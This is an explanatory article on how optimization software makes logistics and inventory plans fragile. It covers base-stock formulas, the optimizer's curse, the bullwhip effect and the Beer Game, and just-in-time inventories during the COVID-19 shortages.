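# How optimization made logistics and inventory systems fragile, and how operators responded

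## How ordering and scheduling software decides, and what makes a plan fragile

Logistics is the work of storing goods and moving them to the people who need them. Most large companies leave part of this work to mathematical optimization software, which scores possible plans by a formula and selects the one with the best score. Retailers order stock this way, and airlines, railroads and trucking firms use similar programs to assign vehicles and crews. After the shortages and transport breakdowns of the early 2020s, critics argued that years of optimization had removed the spare stock, staff and time that would have absorbed the shocks. This criticism fits some cases much better than others, and telling them apart requires knowing something about how the software chooses a plan.

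Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, write that a company must decide where to keep a product, when to reorder it and how much to order. The mathematics for these decisions began with a formula for a single product with constant demand, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding goods. By the 1950s researchers working on military supply had extended it to uncertain demand and to networks of depots.

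The scale is newer. Amazon forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day. The same system chooses which products to stock, how many of each and in which warehouses, according to Amazon Science, the company's research site. The site also reports that two of the vice presidents in charge gave a talk about it titled "Hands-off-the-wheel automation". Ordinary firms use simpler versions. *Key Concepts*, edX's notes for a supply-chain course, covers the stocking rules that companies use most. These rules come built into the business software that also keeps their orders and stock records.

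### Objective functions, constraints and solvers

The objective function is the quantity that an optimizer minimizes or maximizes, such as total cost. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet, such as staying within a truck's capacity or the legal limit on a driver's hours. A solver is software that searches the plans that meet the constraints for the one with the best objective value. Google's *About OR-Tools*, which describes a library of solvers, mentions assigning people to jobs as a typical use.

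A dispatcher has to assign two drivers, Ana and Ben, to two routes. Ana would cost $40 on the northern route and $50 on the southern one, while Ben would cost $45 and $70. If the dispatcher starts with the cheapest pairing, Ana goes north for $40 and Ben has to go south for $70, for a total of $110. A solver compares whole plans and finds that sending Ana south and Ben north costs $95. With ten drivers and ten routes, there are 3,628,800 possible plans, and the solver has a considerable advantage over a person planning by hand.

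Anything left out of the objective and the constraints has no effect on the plan. If something costs money in the objective and earns nothing there, the solver cuts it to the minimum that the constraints allow. Suppose a bus company minimizes the number of drivers and requires a ten-minute gap between runs. The solver will shrink gaps to ten minutes wherever that saves a driver. If a driver has several such runs in a row and the first ends 30 minutes late, the second starts 20 minutes late and the third 10 minutes late, even if the driver gives up every break to catch up. Half-hour gaps would have stopped the delay after the first run, but on normal days the extra time would have looked like a waste of drivers' pay.

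### The base-stock rule

Stock levels follow from a similar piece of reasoning. Imagine a shop that must choose its stock, S, before it learns the period's demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs b, and each unit left on the shelf costs h. Let F(S) be the probability that demand is no higher than S. An extra unit then stays on the shelf with probability F(S), which costs h, and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − F(S), which saves b. The shop should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal:

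h × F(S) = b × (1 − F(S)), so F(S) = b / (b + h).

The shop should stock enough to meet all demand with probability b/(b + h), which textbooks call the critical ratio. In an example from Seoul National University lecture slides, a missed sale costs 80 and a leftover unit costs 20. The ratio is 0.80, so the seller should accept a one-in-five chance of running out.

A firm that reorders all the time has to allow for the lead time, which is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. Nothing it orders today can help until the lead time has passed. It therefore sets a base-stock level, a target for stock on hand plus stock on order, less backorders (sales it has promised but not yet filled), and each new order restores the total to that target. If demand is independent from week to week and roughly follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ per week, the level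 for a lead time of L weeks is

S = μL + zσ√L.

The term μL covers expected demand, and zσ√L is the safety stock, which is held beyond expected demand to cover variation. The formula uses √L because the variances of demand in separate weeks add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of their sum. The critical ratio sets z, the number of standard deviations of protection. *Inventory Basics* (Willems, 2001) gives a z of 1.645 for 95 percent protection.

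In this example, weekly demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and the lead time is 4 weeks. Each unit short costs $19 a week and each unit in stock costs $1, so the critical ratio is 19/20, or 95 percent. Demand over the lead time averages 400 units, with a standard deviation of 20 × √4 = 40. The base-stock level is 400 + 1.645 × 40, or about 466 units, of which 66 are safety stock.

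The table shows what happens to a firm that stays at 466 while the lead time grows. The costs apply if customers wait for late goods and the longer lead time persists.

| Lead time | Mean demand over it | Level needed for 95% protection | Chance that 466 units suffice | Average weekly cost at 466 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 400 | 466 | 95% | $82 |
| 5 weeks | 500 | 574 | 22% | about $760 |
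| 6 weeks | 600 | 681 | 0.3% | about $2,550 |
| 8 weeks | 800 | 893 | practically nil | about $6,350 |

One extra week of lead time cuts the firm's protection against a shortage from 95 percent to 22 percent. If the lead time doubles, a shortage is almost certain, and the firm needs about 893 units to restore 95 percent protection. At that level, the weekly cost would be only about $117.

For a four-week lead time and those two costs, no other base-stock level does better on average than the one the rule gives. Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio (2026) note in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* that rules of this form are the best possible when customers wait for late goods. But the safety stock covers ordinary variation in demand around a known mean over a known lead time, and does not protect against a change in the mean or the lead time. Willems lists "reliable replenishment process"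 among the model's assumptions and leaves random lead times to later extensions.

An example in the same lecture note shows how small that protection can be. A maker of plastic bottles sells 200 a day, orders plastic every ten working days and waits five more for delivery. The firm, which the note describes as conservative about inventory, chooses 98 percent protection. Its safety stock is enough plastic for 85 bottles, less than half a day's sales, so a delivery one day late would almost certainly leave it short.

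A planner can include unreliable delivery in the formula. If the four-week lead time in the table's example varies with a standard deviation of one week, the safety stock rises from 66 units to about 177. A steady six-week lead time would need only 81. As the University of Iowa's *Reorder Point* notes, a longer but steady lead time can be preferable to a shorter and erratic one.

### A buffer missing from the objective

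A buffer is spare stock, capacity, staff or time that is idle in normal conditions and absorbs shocks. A plan is fragile if it loses far more than a less tuned plan when conditions leave the range it was tuned for. Optimization can produce fragile plans in three ways. The bus timetable illustrates the simplest, in which the objective penalizes the buffer but doesn't count its benefit, so the solver removes it.

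Forecasting a rare delay does not always protect a firm from it. Suppose the firm in the worked example knows that the lead time will be eight weeks in 4 percent of cases, and includes this in its forecast. The critical-ratio rule raises the base-stock level only from 466 to about 492, because the firm already accepts a shortage in 5 percent of cases. If the delay occurred in 6 percent of cases, the recommended level would jump to about 745. A firm can therefore forecast the delay accurately and minimize its average cost, yet have almost no stock to cover the delay when it comes. Whether this is a mistake depends on how well the $19 charge per missing unit reflects the firm's real losses. A long shortage may stop an assembly line or drive customers away for good, and a fixed charge per unit leaves out those losses.

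Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied the general pattern in a toy model of a forest. Trees stand on a grid, and when a spark hits one, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. Sparks are more likely in some places than in others. The layout that saves the most timber on average puts firebreaks close together where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands where they are rare. Average yields exceed 90 percent on a 32 by 32 grid. But if the pattern of sparks changes, fires reach the large stands, and a single tree in the wrong place lets a fire through a firebreak. Carlson and Doyle describe such designs as robust to the uncertainty they were built for and hypersensitive to everything else.

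*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) suggests that fragility can come from the choice of objective rather than from optimization itself. Newman and colleagues optimized the same kind of forest with an objective that counts a huge fire as much worse than several small fires of the same total size. In their most cautious version, average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.888, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. So in this model most of the danger came from maximizing the plain average, and removing it reduced the yield by less than two percent. They warn that the loss could be larger in other models, and they only conjecture that the cautious forest also copes better when the pattern of sparks changes. The model's figures can't be used to estimate costs for a real warehouse.

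### Errors in the inputs and the optimizer's curse

A solver can also have the right objective but the wrong numbers. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that firms find the costs b and h hard to measure, partly because no one sees the sales that an empty shelf prevented. Their ordering system for Tmall, the online store of the Chinese company Alibaba, therefore uses the share of days that end in a stockout and the average time a unit spends in stock. These are proxy measures, measurable quantities that a system optimizes in place of the broader result people want. They are sensible, but the stockout measure treats a day that ends ten units short the same as a day that ends a thousand short, and that difference matters in a crisis.

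Estimates of demand have similar gaps. According to edX, most companies do not track their forecast errors in enough detail to set stock levels from them, so they use the past variability of demand instead. Amiri and colleagues observe that much inventory theory still assumes a demand pattern that never changes, although real markets shift abruptly. They designed ordering methods that detect a change in demand and start learning the pattern again. Their mathematical guarantees are weakest where customers leave when an item is out of stock and replacements take time to arrive, as happens in much of retailing. Once a shop has run out, its sales data show only that demand was at least as high as the stock. Supply can shift too. After China tightened its export controls in 2025, 40 percent of European firms in one survey reported delays in getting licenses.

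Optimization tends to keep input errors from canceling out, which makes them matter more. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) made the reason well known. When a decision-maker ranks options by imperfect estimates and takes the best, the chosen option's value tends to be overestimated. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased on its own, because an option is more likely to rank first when error has inflated its estimate.

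Suppose three carriers would each cost $100 a shipment, and the company's estimates of those costs are unbiased but have a standard deviation of $10. The lowest of the three estimates will average about $91.50. If the company signs with that carrier and budgets for the estimate, it will still pay $100, which is $8.50 over budget on average. With thirty such carriers, the lowest estimate averages about $80, so the estimated saving grows to about $20 while the actual saving is still zero.

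The effect shrinks slowly as the true values of the options move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the original paper's figures for the disappointment that remains. When the true values of neighboring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimates, the decision-maker picks the right option 73 percent of the time but is still disappointed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, up from the 0.22 first reported.

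Solvers that work from historical data have the same problem. A plan that minimizes cost over past records partly fits chance events in those records, so on average it costs more in use than it does in the records. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives a short proof. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. Of these, 53 evaluated the new policy using a statistical model's predictions, which can overstate gains for the same reason. The paper also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still reported employment gains of about 60 percent, and testing the policy on separate data did not fix the problem. The published gains may still be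 real, and one of the original teams has since produced estimates by a sounder method, but a large forecast saving is weak evidence of a real one.

Overruns of this kind usually just mean that results are worse than expected. They make a plan fragile when the underlying error understates how much buffer the plan needs. For example, a program that picks the cheapest of thirty suppliers, counting the stock needed to cover each one's delays, will tend to favor a supplier whose delays are understated in the records. It will then use the same records to set the safety stock, which will tend to be too small.

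### Parts that firms optimize separately

A supply chain can be fragile even when every firm in it has a sensible objective and sound data, because each firm optimizes its own part. For example, variation in orders grows as they pass from shops up to factories. Another example is how much firms spend on keeping their suppliers dependable.

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model an economy in which every product needs several custom-made inputs. A firm can produce only if, for each input, at least one of its suppliers can produce and the link to that supplier works. Suppose each firm needs two inputs, has two possible suppliers for each, and sits at the end of a very long chain of such firms. Solving the model for this case gives a threshold, which Elliott and colleagues call a precipice, where links work 84.4 percent of the time. If links become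 slightly less reliable than that, the share of firms that can produce falls from about 79 percent to zero.

Separate firms may well end up with a supply network that a small shock would bring down by weakening every link at once, and this can happen across a whole range of conditions. A firm that strengthens its links bears the full cost, while firms further down the chain share the benefit, so each firm spends too little. A central planner would never leave the economy this fragile. Day to day the network looks healthy, since a fire at one factory or a strike at another does almost no damage overall.

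Separate decisions do not always have this effect. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divided the model forest among many owners, each of whom maximized the yield of a private plot. The forest stayed fairly robust, and with more owners it became more uniform and less sensitive to changes in where lightning struck. Without coordination, the owners could not tailor the whole forest to one forecast. Both results come from models, and deciding which better resembles a real supply chain requires evidence about that chain.

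### Four questions for judging a case

Tuned systems can fail in costly ways for reasons other than fragility. One is plain inefficiency. A firm that holds 700 units when 466 would do wastes money every week, but it copes with a late ship better than its rivals do. Another is bad luck within the planned range. A firm with 95 percent protection should expect to run short about one time in twenty, so such a shortage doesn't show that the plan was wrong. A third is a shock so large that no affordable buffer would have mattered. If deliveries stop for six months, a firm with 893 units runs out a few weeks after a firm with 466.

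Four questions help to separate these from cases where optimization did the damage.

1. **Was something optimized?** A company may have run a solver, or its managers may have steered by a single efficiency measure. Simple neglect, such as old equipment that no one replaced, needs a different explanation unless the pursuit of that measure led to it.
2. **Did that remove or ignore a buffer?** There should be an identifiable reserve of stock, staff, capacity or time that the company cut, or never built because its objective gave no credit for it.
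3. **Did the damage pass through that gap?** If the worked example's firm runs short because its lead time doubled, it did. If a flood ruins the warehouse, the thin safety stock is beside the point, and a larger one would have been under water too.
4. **Did less optimized comparators do better?** These may be rival firms, other regions or the same company before the change. They need to have faced roughly the same shock.

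The comparison with other firms is usually the hardest to make fairly, because firms with large reserves may also have better managers or more cash, which would have helped them anyway. The result also depends on the period studied. A large reserve will look wise in a study of the crisis alone and wasteful in one that ends the year before. In the worked example, a firm that kept 893 units at all times would spend about $493 a week in normal conditions, against $82 for the firm with 466. The firm with the larger stock spends less overall only if the eight-week lead time applies in more than about one week in sixteen.

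## The bullwhip effect: how locally optimal orders amplify demand

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more as they pass from shops up to factories. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, credit the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. Consumers bought the company's Pampers diapers at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

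A supplier that sees only its customers' orders will sometimes build capacity it doesn't need and at other times pay for overtime and rush shipping. It also needs more safety stock than its customers' sales would justify. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Sloan Management Review*, cited grocery industry studies that found more than 100 days' worth of goods between the end of the production line and the shop shelf.

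Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described the effect in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) and attributed it to companies' structure and ordering policies. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the people placing orders are making a mistake. If they are, training or better software should fix the problem. If each firm's orders already minimize its own costs, better optimization inside the firm won't help and could make the swings in orders worse.

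### The Beer Game

MIT developed the Beer Distribution Game to show management students how such swings arise. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week a player receives an order from the next position down the chain, ships what beer is available, and decides how much to order from the next position up or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and shipments both take time, so a delivery arrives about three weeks after the order at best, and later if the supplier has run out.

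Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs $1.00. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The chain starts in balance, with 12 cases in each inventory and a flow of 4 cases a week. The only disturbance comes in week 5, when customers' demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there.

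Sterman began with records from 48 games for *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. He kept only the 11 games, with 44 players in total, that had reliable records. Games with the largest swings were slightly more likely to contain bookkeeping errors, so the sample makes the players' performance look slightly better than it was.

| Position | Largest weekly order (cases) | Variance of orders | Average cost | Benchmark cost |
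|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | $380 | $54 |

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. Stock ran out at one position after another, and backlogs peaked between weeks 20 and 25. Then the delayed beer arrived all at once and piled up.

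For the benchmark, Sterman had a computer play all four positions with a simple ordering rule and searched for the settings with the lowest cost. The best settings amount to a base-stock rule with a fixed level, in which each position counts every case on order and never revises its forecast. Sterman chose these settings knowing the actual demand, which the players did not, but the rule itself uses only information that each player could see.

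To find out what the players did differently, Sterman fitted this rule to each one's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order).

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct in one week, and β is the share of goods already on order that the player takes into account. The rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in a typical player's orders. The average β was only 0.34, and just five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds. Sterman compares players who overlook goods on order to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes and stops only when the first one arrives.

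Team Grizzly's factory player ignored what was already on order (a β of zero) and tried to make up 65 percent of the shortfall every week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the player raised production orders from 4 to 50, and the factory later held 69 unwanted cases. The Suds team's factory player counted everything on order. That player faced an even larger surge, with orders of up to 50 cases, but responded with a slightly smaller surge in production orders.

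After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases a week, and they blamed the customers for their losses. Many said better forecasts would have helped, but a player who ignores goods already on order would order too much even with a perfect forecast. Sterman's players included both students and executives. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents played the game, cites several studies where students and managers got comparable results.

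### Four causes among firms that minimize their costs

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) asked whether the bullwhip effect would occur even if nobody made mistakes. They began with a shop where the effect does not arise. The shop doesn't use past sales to forecast, its supplier never runs short, there is no fixed cost for placing an order, and the purchase price never changes. Its best policy is then to keep a fixed base-stock level, so each order replaces what the shop has just sold, and orders vary exactly as much as sales. If any one of the four conditions fails, a cost-minimizing shop has a reason to place orders that vary more than its sales.

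Forecast updating amplifies swings in demand when a busy week makes the next one likely to be busy too. Suppose a shop sells 100 units in an average week, and half of any departure from that average carries over into the following week. After an average week, it sells 120. It should expect to sell 10 units more than usual the next week, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25 more in the weeks after that. If its next order has to cover those four weeks, it should raise its base-stock level by their sum, about 19 units. It therefore orders 139 units, 120 to replace what it sold and 19 to reach the higher target. A slow week leads to an equally exaggerated cut. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the variance of this shop's orders is 2.8 times the variance of its sales. If each order had to cover only one week, the ratio would be 1.75.

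Companies batch orders because each order has a fixed cost, such as paperwork or a truck that costs the same half empty as full. Suppose a supplier serves 20 shops that each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and order once every five days. Customers' total purchases then have a standard deviation of about 13 units a day. If the shops pick their ordering days at random, the supplier's daily orders have a standard deviation of about 90. If all 20 order on the same day, it is about 400. If four shops order on each of the five days, it is about 13. Orders often coincide because many plants run their planning software on the same monthly cycle. Some manufacturers receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders in the last week.

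Price promotions make it sensible to buy ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer fills its stock to 100 units when the manufacturer offers a discount. It then orders nothing until stock drops below 30 in the fourth period, and after that it only tops up to 30 until the price falls again in the ninth. Customers buy throughout, but the manufacturer receives a large order, then none, then small ones.

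Rationing gives shops a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two shops need 100 units each, and a manufacturer with only 120 units divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order 100, each gets 60. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 80 and the other gets 40. The other shop now has the same reason to double its order, and once it does, each gets 60 again. The manufacturer then sees demand for 400 units when customers want 200. In the paper's model, shops limit their exaggeration because they don't know how much the manufacturer will have and might receive everything they order. They still order more than they need, and the same incentive led buyers to place duplicate orders in the later chip shortage.

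All four responses are rational given the firm's own costs. Forecast updating and batching come from how a firm manages its stock, but the supplier sets the rules for promotions and rationing and can change them. General Motors divided scarce products among dealers according to their past sales, so a dealer gained nothing by padding an order. Hewlett-Packard and Sun were among the companies that limited how much a buyer could revise an order. In a typical contract, the buyer sent a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, could change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later and by up to 15 percent four weeks after that, and then had to buy the final amount. Procter & Gamble moved from promotions to steady low prices, although some retailers objected.

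### How much forecasting amplifies orders

In Lee and colleagues' forecasting model, the shop is right to react to a busy week. Chen and colleagues modeled a shop whose average demand never changes but has to be estimated. The shop averages its last p weeks of demand and sets its base-stock level at L times that average, plus any safety stock. L is the number of weeks the stock must cover, which Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, defines as the lead time plus one.

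Each week the newest demand enters the average and the oldest one drops out, so the base-stock level moves by L/p times the difference between them. Leaving safety stock aside, the shop orders

newest demand + (L/p) × (newest demand − oldest demand).

This equals (1 + L/p) times the newest demand minus L/p times the oldest. If weekly demands are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², or

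1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For L = 4 and p = 10, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The variance of the shop's orders is more than double the variance of customer demand, even though its customers are behaving as before.

Further up the chain, the ratios multiply if every firm forecasts from the orders it receives. If the retailer instead shares its sales data and every firm uses the same average, the formula is applied once, using the sum of the L values.

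| Stages above the customer | Variance ratio without shared demand data | Variance ratio with shared demand data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 9.32 |

Sharing the data removes more than half of the variance at the fourth stage, but orders there still vary more than nine times as much as sales. Each firm still has to estimate demand, and firms further up the chain must adjust for all the lead times below them.

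The formula assumes that customers' demand is independent from week to week with a constant mean, that lead times are fixed, and that customers wait for late goods. It also assumes that firms can return surplus goods for free, since a sharp fall in demand can make the calculated order negative. Chen and colleagues report from simulations that this last assumption makes little difference. The ratio is exact for a firm that holds no separately calculated safety stock. For other firms it is a lower bound, because they also revise their estimate of how variable demand is. The same bound applies to the combined orders of many retailers, so adding retailers doesn't reduce the effect.

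The choice of forecast can matter more than shared data. If every firm averaged 40 weeks of demand instead of 10, the ratio after four stages would be only about 2.2, even if the firms shared no data. But a 40-week average takes most of a year to catch up with a real change in demand. Many firms use exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks the most weight. Replacing the 10-week average with an equally accurate smoothing forecast raises the ratio at a single stage from 2.12 to 3.04. Software that also estimates a trend adds still more variation, even when demand has no trend.

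### Sensible forecasts or forgotten orders

Lee and colleagues interpreted the Beer Game differently. Players don't know the pattern of demand, so they have good reason to treat a jump in orders as a sign of future demand and to order more. From their own experience with the game, Lee and colleagues agreed that players also neglect goods already on order.

Good forecasting cannot explain that neglect. A firm in their model may raise its base-stock level sharply after a busy week, but it then subtracts every unit already on order, while Sterman's players subtracted about a third. When Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later ran a version of the game in which every player knew the distribution of customer demand in advance, orders still grew more variable on their way to the factory.

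Companies are less likely than the game's players to overlook goods already on order. Software that follows a base-stock rule counts those goods by definition, and Sterman wrote that it is "not credible" that managers forget their own orders. He suspected that a similar neglect occurs across whole markets. Each firm in commercial construction or electronic components knows its own pending projects but not its competitors', so they can all respond to the same shortage at once. Although neglect accounts for much of the damage in the game, Lee and colleagues' four causes are a more plausible explanation of the bullwhip effect at a company with competent ordering software.

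### Measurements from real companies

Researchers have documented the bullwhip effect in case studies of soup, pasta and toys, but they are more likely to write up a company that has it. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) looked at whole American industries instead. An industry counted as amplifying if the flow of goods into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries generally amplified, but retail industries and most manufacturing industries did not.

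The main reason was seasonality. Industries with strongly seasonal sales tend to buy or produce ahead of the peak, so their orders are smoother than their sales. Of the 75 industries in the study, 39 amplified demand in the raw figures and 61 did so after seasonal adjustment.

*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) uses quarterly accounts from individual American companies between 1974 and 2008. The abstract reports a sample of 4,689 firms, but the table of the final sample lists 4,297. About 65 percent of the firms amplified demand. The variance of a firm's orders exceeded the variance of its demand by 15.8 percent on average, with a median of 6.7 percent.

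On average, orders were 20 percent more variable than demand in manufacturing and 18 percent more variable in wholesaling. In retailing they were about 3 percent less variable, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. General merchandise stores smoothed the most, with orders 26 percent less variable than demand. Electronics manufacturers were near the other extreme, with orders 29 percent more variable.

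Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from adding firms together. Retailers all prepare for Christmas at the same time, so their seasonal smoothing remains in an industry total, whereas one firm's surprise tends to cancel out another's. When Bray and Mendelson grouped the firms in their sample into broad industries, the average amplification fell from 15.8 percent to roughly zero.

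Even the firm-level figures are far below those in the game and the formula. If the effects multiply along a chain, an average retailer, a wholesaler and two manufacturers would raise the variance by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 20 in the worked example. Part of the gap arises because quarterly totals for a whole company don't show weekly swings in single products. But many firms also smooth demand deliberately, which the simple models leave out.

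The timing of the amplification is also evidence that panic was not its only cause. Bray and Mendelson estimate that about half of the amplification came from demand changes that firms learned of less than a quarter ahead, and another 30 percent from changes they knew of more than nine months ahead.

### Shared sales data and supplier-managed stock

The best-known remedy is to show suppliers what customers actually buy. By 1997 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple were asking their resellers for sales data. Procter & Gamble went further with Wal-Mart and managed the retailer's stock of diapers itself. In this arrangement, called vendor-managed inventory, the supplier sees the retailer's sales and stock and decides what to send. The two companies need only one forecast between them, and the supplier no longer has to guess customer demand from the retailer's orders.

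Lee and colleagues list which companies had adopted these remedies but give no figures for how much they helped. The cleanest test is a laboratory experiment by Croson and Donohue, who let Beer Game players see the stock at every position in the chain and found that orders swung less. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes a large replication project that repeated this experiment and nine others at several sites, with results in line with the originals. The players saw stock levels rather than sales data, so the experiment supports sharing information in general more than any one commercial system.

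Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification in real companies was a third lower in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. They split the sample at 1995 because the price of information technology began to fall much faster around then. The drop would fit with shared data having helped, but shorter lead times or better forecasting inside firms could also have caused it.

The bullwhip effect arises because each company does what is best for itself, and this also makes data sharing difficult. The retailer has to hand over data it has traditionally kept private, while much of the benefit goes to the supplier. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that they could give retailers no reason to agree except the possibility of splitting the gains.

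### The four questions

The bullwhip effect only partly meets the test of cause. In all four of Lee and colleagues' models, firms optimize their own costs of ordering, holding stock and running short. The Beer Game is weaker evidence that optimization is the cause, because its players tried to minimize costs and did it badly.

Stock could act as a buffer that keeps production steady while sales rise and fall. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm does best to smooth production if changing the production rate costs it more than having the wrong amount of stock, but if stock errors cost more, its best policy can be to amplify swings in demand. A shop pays for its own stock errors, while its supplier pays for most of the changes in production. Even if the shop holds plenty of stock, its objective doesn't include the benefit of using that stock to steady the supplier's production.

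It is harder to show that this gap causes serious damage. In the game, customers' demand changed only once, so the players' orders caused nearly all the losses, but much of this was because players neglected goods already on order. Bray and Mendelson measured how much real companies' orders varied, but not what that variation cost suppliers. Lee and colleagues quote a 1993 trade estimate of 12.5 to 25 percent in excess costs, which is too rough to settle the question.

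The evidence is mixed on whether less optimized ordering works better. In the Beer Game, costs under a properly applied base-stock rule were a tenth of those under human judgment. In Chen and colleagues' model, a firm that updates its forecast more slowly causes smaller swings in orders but is slower to notice a lasting change in demand. About a third of the companies in Bray and Mendelson's sample did not amplify demand, though steady orders in ordinary years don't show that a firm would fare better in a crisis.

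## Just-in-time inventories and the pandemic shortages

During the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns closed factories in early 2020, and over the next two years buyers struggled to get cars, furniture, electronics and many other goods. By October 2021 most supply-chain analysts blamed the shortages on just-in-time manufacturing, according to Fortune (2021). In this method, inputs arrive as a factory needs them, so the factory holds little stock and one late component can stop production.

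The charge against just-in-time inventories combines three claims, each larger than the last. The first is that firms with little stock suffered more than others when supplies failed, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The second is that thin stocks made the shortages worse across the economy, which is much less certain. The third is that companies were wrong to cut their stocks, and the evidence is mostly against it.

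### What Toyota built and what other companies copied

Toyota developed just-in-time after the Second World War to run its assembly plants. When workers on the line use parts, they fetch the same number from the workshop that makes them, and the workshop makes only enough to replace what they took. This works only if small batches are cheap to make. In the classic formula for order size, the best batch size is proportional to the square root of the fixed setup cost. Cutting the setup cost by 99 percent cuts the best batch size by 90 percent, and average stock falls with it. Toyota lowered its setup costs by finding a quick way to change dies, the tools that shape metal parts.

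Small batches also expose mistakes, because a faulty part reaches the line soon after it is made. *Just-in-time for supply chains in turbulent times* (Choi, Netland and colleagues, 2023) describes high quality and short lead times as the original aims of just-in-time. Yossi Sheffi, director of MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, makes a similar point in the center's *Pandemic Shortages Haven’t Shattered the Case for ‘Just-in-Time’ Supply Chains* (2022). A factory with a closely timed flow of parts can't tolerate many defects, so its managers have to find the causes and fix them.

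Toyota extended the method to suppliers close to its plants. Its factory in Georgetown, Kentucky, keeps hardly any car seats in stock, because Johnson Controls makes them nearby as the factory needs them.

Other companies found the low stock easier to copy than the rest of the system. Inventory is the most visible kind of waste, and cutting it frees cash. Choi and colleagues also blame early books with titles such as *Zero Inventories*, and consultants who presented stock as pure waste. Companies came to treat the stock level as a measure of how well production was run, and many simply moved stock onto their suppliers' books, for instance through vendor-managed inventory. They also bought more parts from other continents, and a defect in those parts might go unnoticed until an inspection three months later.

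Choi and colleagues conclude that companies got into trouble because they had abandoned Toyota's principles, and that the press made just-in-time a scapegoat. They defend Toyota's method but concede much of the critics' case against the companies that copied it, writing that these firms had shifted their versions toward low cost and away from responsiveness.

Biçer (2025) writes in *Economic Theory's Sweet Spot* that lean manufacturers, a broader name for those using Toyota-style methods, cut redundancy and idleness as well as rework. A philosophy of cutting idleness will itself tend to remove buffers unless someone argues for keeping them.

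### The case that demand caused the shortages

Sheffi replied more fully to the critics in *What Everyone Gets Wrong About the Never-Ending COVID-19 Supply Chain Crisis* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021). He attributed the shortages to soaring demand that suppliers could not meet and to government intervention.

When offices and schools closed, people bought computers, furniture, toys and home equipment. The American government put trillions of dollars into the economy, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero. Its chairman, Jerome Powell, said in June 2021 that it was "a heck of a lot easier to create demand" than to restore supply. Ships waited for weeks outside major ports, holding containers that exporters needed for their next loads. The price of shipping a container from Asia to the American East Coast rose from around $1,400 to around $20,000.

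Many companies then made the shortages worse by ordering far more than they needed because they feared rationing. In Lee and colleagues' model, buyers limit such over-ordering because they might receive the full order. But according to Sheffi, supply contracts removed that risk by letting industrial customers return unused parts for a refund. Suppliers suspected that the orders would not last, so they hesitated to build new capacity.

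Sheffi also argues that extra stock would often have been the wrong stock. Stockpiled dress slacks would not have met the demand for sweatpants from people working from home. A just-in-time firm has close links with its suppliers and few goods already committed to production, so it can quickly change what it makes.

Choi and colleagues add the example of toilet paper. Panic buying caused shortages in the first months of the pandemic, even though the industry had never used just-in-time methods. Paper mills take a long time to switch products, so they make each one in long runs and hold large inventories.

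*Supply chains aren't broken, it's more a question of demand* (2021), from the Swiss business school IMD, reached a similar conclusion. But neither it nor Sheffi estimates how much of the shortage came from demand and how much from supply. Prices and volumes give a rough indication, because a surge in demand raises both, while a failure of supply raises prices and lowers volumes.

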